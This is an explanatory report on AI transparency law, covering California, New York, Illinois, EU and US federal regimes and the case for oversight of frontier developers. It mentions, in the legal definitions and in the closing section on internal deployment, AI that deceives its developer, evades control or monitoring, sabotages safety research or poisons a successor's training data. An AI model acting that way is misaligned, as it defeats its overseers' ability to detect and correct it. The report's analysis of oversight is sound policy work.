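# Transparency requirements on private AI developers: the case for oversight and the problem of regulators who cannot interpret what they are told

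## What developers know, what governments know, and how disclosure is meant to work

Transparency requirements oblige AI developers to tell the public or a government what their systems can do, how they test them, and what has gone wrong. The rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which several laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted transparency requirements.

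The dispute over transparency requirements is about whether governments need information from inside private AI companies to write sound rules, and whether disclosure is worth the burden if officials cannot interpret what they receive. Another question is whether companies should volunteer information before they are required to.

### Why frontier development is hard to see

An important part of a frontier model's development and use takes place inside the company that makes it. The company trains the model on data it seldom describes in detail and tests it, among other things, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Employees also start using the model for their own work, often before any customer can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this last stage, internal deployment, as making a system available exclusively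 within the organization that developed it.

Outsiders can easily miss a model that a developer uses only internally. Once a product is on the market, people can learn about it without its maker's cooperation, because users report problems, researchers test it and journalists write about it. When only employees use a model, a regulator has no independent way to establish that it exists or what it can do. Legal power to demand documents is of limited help, since an official must already know which company and which system to ask about. The internal version may also be riskier than the one customers eventually get. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they may let internal systems change company code or launch new training runs.

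Outsiders cannot find out what developers know by building a copy of their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

Anthropic put an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and published its account of the model on April 7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organizations, test the model, but in the six weeks before publication the company largely decided who would learn what the model could do, and when.

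Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, and this kind of information asymmetry is much older than AI. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of American disclosure laws on matters such as food labels and toxic pollution, starts from the premise that manufacturers always have exclusive access to some information about their products and compelling reasons to keep much of it confidential. AI companies' reasons include protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts these as legitimate but adds that silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a rough measure of the gap, citing a 2024 index that scored major developers on their openness. They averaged 31% for openness about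 how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use.

Besides documents, an authority needs regulatory capacity, which is the staff, expertise, tools and legal powers to interpret information and act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four traits that a government recipient should have: the ability to keep sensitive material safe, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. An authority can easily have some of these and lack others. Competence may be the hardest to acquire, since governments generally struggle to recruit technical specialists and, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, few fields face fiercer competition for talent than AI.

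### Who receives the information

Kolt and colleagues, a group from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, give reporting three goals. It should alert government and industry to new risks. It should push developers toward better safety practices, partly because they learn from one another's failures and partly because they expect outside scrutiny. And it should tell policymakers enough to decide what to regulate and how. Because these goals call for different audiences, the proposal would give each audience different information. Only governments would receive details of training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers that also report would receive information about test results, accidents and safeguards.

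Transparency can be sorted the same way, by who receives the information. The public usually gets a transparency report, which companies call a system card or model card. It accompanies a model and describes its uses, limits and risk tests. Anthropic published a card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, even though it had decided not to release the model for general use. Competitors and would-be attackers can also read these documents, which limits what a company can sensibly include.

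Developers give other information to an authority in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. The argument for secrecy is strong in this case, because a published method could help attackers before organizations have moved to newer encryption. But secrecy also means that almost everyone else has to take the seriousness of the problem on trust.

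Evaluators with direct access, by contrast, can run the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with Mythos Preview and reported the results in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Pre-release access means that a government or outside evaluator can test a model before the public can use it.

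A company can use all of these channels for the same model. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a high-level summary of how they use their models internally and share the sensitive detail only with regulators or trusted evaluators.

### Four steps from disclosure to lower risk

Publishing or filing a report makes people safer only if it changes what someone does. Fung and colleagues describe how successful disclosure laws work as an "action cycle". A law compels an organization to release new information, users notice it and change what they do, and the organization notices that change and responds. Los Angeles County, for instance, requires restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. Customers shifted toward restaurants with good grades, and hygiene improved.

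For frontier AI, where the reader is more often an official than a customer, the cycle comes down to four steps:

1. The developer knows the truth about its model and reports it.
2. A reader understands the report.
3. The reader can act on it, or press others to act.
4. The developer changes its conduct in a way that lowers the risk.

Disclosure can fail before a report reaches anyone. A developer may never have run the test that would have revealed the danger, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. A developer may also misreport, by accident or on purpose. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify a report on internal models without access to those models, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later use the written record against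 them. That argument seems more persuasive for claims that later events could prove false than for vague assurances.

Older disclosure laws offer examples of failure at later stages, after the information has been disclosed. Fung and colleagues write that most American shoppers did not understand what a food label meant by "protein" or "calorie". Labels on hazardous workplace chemicals had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little say over conditions. After the government began publishing figures on toxic pollution, manufacturers cut their overall releases, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

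If any step fails, the report brings no benefit, but the developer has still spent staff time on it and exposed some of its secrets, and the authority has another sensitive file to protect from theft. However, companies sometimes change before anyone has read their reports. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. Still, a company has little reason to act early unless it expects somebody to understand the information and react.

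### One test result, two readers

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, finds that it could give real help to hackers, and reports the result honestly, so the first step of disclosure works. AISI's test of Mythos Preview provides realistic numbers. It simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps, and no earlier model had finished the attack.

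The report arrives at a state office that has no specialist. The official who opens it reads that the model succeeded three times and failed seven, but she cannot tell whether that is good news. She does not think to ask how earlier models did, how much computing power the test allowed, or whether anyone was defending the simulated network. She checks that the form is complete and files it. Her office may well have the legal power to demand more, but she does not know what to ask. The developer gets an acknowledgment and releases the model on schedule.

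A specialist at a technical institute who read the same report would see that a 30% success rate is high for an attacker who can try again. If the attempts are independent, five of them give about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). She would also see that the test might overstate the danger, because AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas repeated attempts on a real network might get the attacker noticed. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say for sure whether well-defended systems were at risk. It also found that performance was still improving at the limit of its computing budget, so a better-funded attacker might do better than the test suggested.

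Once the institute understands the result, it can ask the developer for access and run harder tests, or warn the organizations most exposed. Something like this happened in December 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into a simulated network in every completed run, even though it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

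At the last step, an institute with expert readers but no legal authority over releases can recommend a delay or stronger safeguards, but the developer can decline. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defense, but it chose to do so and states that its safety policy did not require it. To complete every step when a developer is reluctant, an authority would probably need both the institute's specialists and the state office's legal powers.

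### Four positions

People disagree about which of these steps work in practice and what to do when one fails. Advocates of government oversight argue that officials need to know what happens inside the companies to write sound rules. Without that knowledge, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Critics of disclosure argue that reporting duties slow developers down without reducing risk, because officials cannot interpret what they receive. Supporters of voluntary disclosure say companies should volunteer information so that lawmakers see less need to regulate them. Advocates of independent checks argue that disclosure does little unless qualified bodies outside the developer's control verify it and binding standards determine what the developer must do about the results.

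## What the law now makes developers disclose

California's disclosure law for frontier developers took effect on January 1, 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027. The European Union (EU) has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on one central duty, which is to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how the developer assesses and limits severe risks.

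### How California settled on disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, including a way to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report's recommendations for a narrower bill, SB 53.

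The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *SB 53*, calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists what its supporters gave up to answer opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also agreed that developers' risk assessments of internal models would not be public. The committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

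### Which companies and which risks SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

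Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
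- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and a fall in the value of a company's shares. It also leaves out some harms that many people would call serious. A chatbot that hurt hundreds of users one at a time would probably not qualify, since the harm must come from a single incident. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a criminal used the model as an assistant and directed each step would not qualify either, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight.

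### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- how it handles risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight.

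The company must review the framework at least once a year.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, and a breach is punishable. Major developers were already publishing voluntary frameworks, but they could ignore them without legal consequences. The company still writes the framework and can change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. A precise promise also carries more legal risk than a vague one, which probably gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework general.

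The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website and a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe other steps it took under its framework. A company that already puts this information in a system card has met the requirement.

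Developers may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### What only the state gets

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, but not when it only uses the model internally. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule.

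Three months between filings is a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before it published an account of the model. A company on the default schedule could do the same between two filings, and the state would learn of the model only when the public did.

Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

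- someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

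Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model but had not yet used it, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed certain categories from earlier drafts to cover only incidents that result in actual harm. The law therefore requires few reports of near misses, which a regulator would most want to study before a disaster.

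An incident report can be brief. The state's form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The office must review reports from developers. Members of the public can also file reports, which the office may review.

These filings and employees' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, it must also publish an anonymized, aggregated report on incidents each year. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the most advanced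 models and their developers. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the aggregated reports may contain very little detail. A report on two loss-of-control incidents, for example, could hardly describe them without identifying the companies.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Developers write nearly all of these documents themselves, so employees are the state's most likely source of information that contradicts them. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. To be protected, staff must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts or policies to forbid these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous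 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act's whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, and the act does not protect disclosures to journalists.

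Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Grounds include failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, breaching one's own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller developers also have duties under the act, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. For any company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so public embarrassment may matter more than the fine.

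### What SB 53 does not require

SB 53 sets no safety standard. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they take account of national and international standards, but the law does not specify which standards to follow or set a limit on acceptable risk. The committee writes that developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

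The law also provides no routine check that developers' reports are true. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but someone first has to notice that it is false.

The developer in the earlier example finds, before release, that its model could give real help to hackers. If the finding is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary at the next scheduled filing. It does not have to file an incident report, because the model has not harmed anyone or deceived its maker. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. The act gives the office no express power to demand the full test, run its own or delay the release. Of the four steps from disclosure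 to lower risk, California has legislated mainly for the first and left the others to whoever reads the documents.

### New York's changes to the model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the final version as closer to California's law than the original, with some marked departures. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. They are nearly identical, but California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate's text of the Assembly version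 of the amending bill (*Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's wording would give a regulator stronger grounds to reject a vague framework.

New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days. Both states define an incident the same way, so New York will receive reports sooner but about the same narrow set of events.

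New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive disclosures, with the power to make rules. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services a much smaller role. Developers in New York need the office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries of internal risk, whereas those in California can choose their own schedule. New York's law explicitly lets the office share those summaries with other government bodies, while the equivalent clause in California refers only to incident reports and employees' reports. From 2028 the New York office will publish an annual report that can include recommendations for changing the law.

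Large developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must name their significant owners and three contacts for official questions, and renew the filing every two years. The filing does not give the office a list of their models. Developers also pay a share of the cost of running the regime, which gives the office funding that does not depend on the state budget.

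The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Hochul had announced the first full-time hire for the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A state-backed research center at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If that happens, New York will have expert scrutiny that California's law does not provide.

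Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general, who brings these cases, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower section of its own.

### What Illinois adds on audits

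Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law follows the core template of the other two states' laws, strengthens the duties on internal whistleblower reporting, and bars local governments from making their own AI rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

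Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require one of frontier developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company can impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor must report on whether the company substantially complied, and the company then publishes a redacted version of the report.

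An Illinois auditor can therefore discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, or that a redaction hides something other than a trade secret. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to check for these problems. But the Illinois auditor measures the developer against a framework the developer wrote, so the audit could confirm that a company followed a weak plan. The audit also need not involve any new testing of the model, at least as Wilson Sonsini describes it. The developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which is normal in financial auditing and a familiar source of conflicts of interest there. There will be no audits to evaluate before 2028.

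### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on a regulator's access to information than on publication. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, including how it trained the model and how much computation and energy that took. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. Companies must also give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, which is the main disclosure the Act guarantees the general public.

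Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoting the state's working group, notes that the regulator can also consider other measures, such as a model's number of business users, and that a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty to test makes it harder for a company to avoid disclosing bad results by running fewer tests.

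A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spells out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards by the time of release. The chapter sets deadlines for a first incident report that depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
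- 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signatories to the code must report the theft of a model even if no one has been hurt yet. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

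For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models on the market before August 2025 comply.

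The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Those duties concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

The main differences among the four regimes are these:

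| | Public receives | Authority receives | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force January 2026) | Framework; transparency report | Office of Emergency Services: internal-risk summaries, incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (January 2027) | Framework; transparency report | DIGIT: the same, plus registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
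| **Illinois SB 315** (January 2027; audits from 2028) | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | Emergency management agency and attorney general: incident reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **EU AI Act** (duties August 2025; fines August 2026) | Summary of training data | AI Office: documentation on request, incident reports; frameworks and model reports under the code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

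### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws, but California and New York have prepared for one. Both let their offices accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report.

The more developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting, audits and risk assessment, and its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the bill covers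 only the handful of companies that spend substantial amounts on AI research and development.

The bill would go well beyond the state laws on verification. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*, the very largest developers would have to use federally licensed outside assessors at least every six months and give them timely access to unredacted material. A developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, the assessor would have 7 days to give an opinion on the response, and a report would reach a federal under secretary within 30 days. The public would see less than the federal government, because the bill exempts assessment reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act. The bill would also give assessors broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. This immunity might attract more firms, but it would weaken one of the usual reasons for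 an auditor to be careful.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced a separate transparency bill on September 24, 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison suggests that they are interested in ordinary users as well as catastrophic risk, but it is slightly awkward because many American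 shoppers misunderstood the food labels that Fung and colleagues studied.

Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. In mid-November, Chip Dispatch still described the major developers' obligations in the United States as a patchwork of state rules on top of voluntary commitments. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

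## The case that governments need to see inside private developers

California and New York require frontier developers to disclose information but set no standard for how safe a model must be. Many advocates of government oversight think disclosure rules should come first, because a government should find out what developers are doing before it decides what else to require of them.

The argument rests on four premises:

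1. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without anyone having planned them.
2. The developer is the first to learn of them.
3. Officials who lack the developer's information will write rules that are too strict, too lax or aimed at the wrong thing.
4. Competition gives each developer reasons to withhold what it knows, so officials cannot count on getting it voluntarily.

If these claims are true, a government should have a legal right to information now, even if it has not decided whether to regulate further. The argument therefore has some appeal for people who are wary of regulation. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay on AI systems that help build their successors, opposes safety standards for frontier models at present, on the grounds that policymakers probably could not design them. But it also treats it as a deficiency that society mostly relies on "faith in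 the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well.

Governments can regulate developers in some ways without knowing much about their models. A legislature could, for instance, make developers pay for any harm their models cause and leave them to find the safest way to work. Proponents of visibility can answer that liability is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, since payment comes after the harm and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The argument that governments need to see inside developers is most convincing for rules that specify particular tests, safeguards or thresholds, because whoever writes those rules has to know what the models can do.

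### The 2023 proposal

The argument, as applied to frontier AI, goes back to a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- a process for setting safety standards;
- registration and reporting requirements, which would give regulators "visibility" into how companies develop frontier models;
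- ways to enforce the standards, such as a supervisory authority that can penalize companies, or a licensing system.

Regulators would learn what is happening inside private AI developers from company disclosures, monitoring and protected whistleblowers. This information would help them choose the right targets and design rules that work.

According to the paper, frontier models need this treatment mainly because nobody specifies most of their abilities in advance. A developer trains a language model on a huge body of text, usually at first just to predict what comes next, and a broad range of skills emerges. Anderljung and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was too specialized to count as a frontier model, but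 the experiment shows how a dangerous ability can go unnoticed in a useful tool until somebody asks for it.

For the same reason, the paper defines frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous abilities. If regulators had to wait for proof of danger, they would learn about a model only after the most useful time to examine it. The paper concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute and suggests a threshold of computing power as a first approximation, the approach American states later took.

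The first two premises are in some tension. If dangerous abilities are hard to detect, the developer may not know about them either, and it can only report what it has found. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore also require thorough risk assessments before release, with outside experts involved, and new assessments when significant information emerges later. They proposed introducing reporting and standards together, rather than collecting information first and setting standards later. SB 53 adopted much of the reporting proposal but not the standards.

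### "Trust but verify"

Lawmakers who act on thin evidence may lock in a bad rule, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends addressing it with "evidence-generating policy", meaning measures that produce the information lawmakers need to choose later ones. Disclosure rules suit this purpose because a mistaken one is probably easier to undo than a mistaken ban or design standard.

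The California working group argues from the early history of the internet that initial choices about design and governance can persist for a long time. That history is a reason to avoid hasty rules, but also a reason not to let companies build an industry around unsafe habits that would later be expensive to change. The working group concludes that developers should assess and reduce risks while designs are still flexible.

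It also argues that lawmakers should accept simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, without waiting for observed harm. Medicine can often insist on randomized trials, but the science of testing AI models is too immature for an equivalent standard. Developers hold much of the remaining evidence, such as the results of their own tests, which makes disclosure more important.

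The report describes its approach as "trust but verify". This means relying on the industry's expertise and letting companies describe their own systems and safety practices, while verifying what they say through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. A later study of how California should implement SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), also uses the phrase.

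The working group supports this approach with case studies from consumer products and energy, which it says show the benefit of combining industry expertise with independent checks on safety claims. Without such checks, cigarette companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades after their own researchers had found evidence of it, and Exxon publicly stressed the uncertainty of global warming while its own scientists made accurate projections of it.

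These precedents fit AI imperfectly. Cigarettes were already killing people when tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas the worst harms from frontier AI are still predictions, so disclosure might reveal less than advocates expect. But the case for disclosure is stronger for AI in another respect, because outside researchers have little to study when a company has not released its model. Independent scientists linked smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers, without seeing the companies' files.

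Governments can also use the information in ways that customers and journalists cannot. The California working group points out that reports of harm may reveal a risk that some agency already has the authority to address, or a gap that needs a new law. Officials also need to know how models are changing because they have to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear defense, and secure computing facilities that no company can replicate. An official who knows which weapons a hostile group is trying to build could recognize the significance of a test result that the developer would miss.

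### Why internal use strengthens the case

Outsiders cannot study internal models, and this matters more because companies increasingly use those models to build the next generation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison the data used to train its successor. A problem could spread to later models before any outsider had seen the first one.

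It is hard for outsiders to tell how far this automation has gone. Barrett (2026) based her account in *AI is now building its own successor* on disclosures from two leading companies, and Anthropic has reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the letter's case depends partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating this research.

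Experts disagree about the effects of using AI to do AI research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, some observers foresee a rapid acceleration that impairs people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Developers hold most of the data that could settle the question.

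Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose. Their definition of an internally deployed model turns on the work it does, such as AI research, writing training code or evaluating other models. It therefore includes a model that customers can also buy, if the developer uses it for these sensitive tasks. They would ask about four categories of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to the company's public models, how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, what share of the company's internal computing it uses, and whether it is much better than public models at something dangerous, such as hacking.
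- **Usage:** which tasks the model performs, whether it typically works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and controls the model, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the model does on tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

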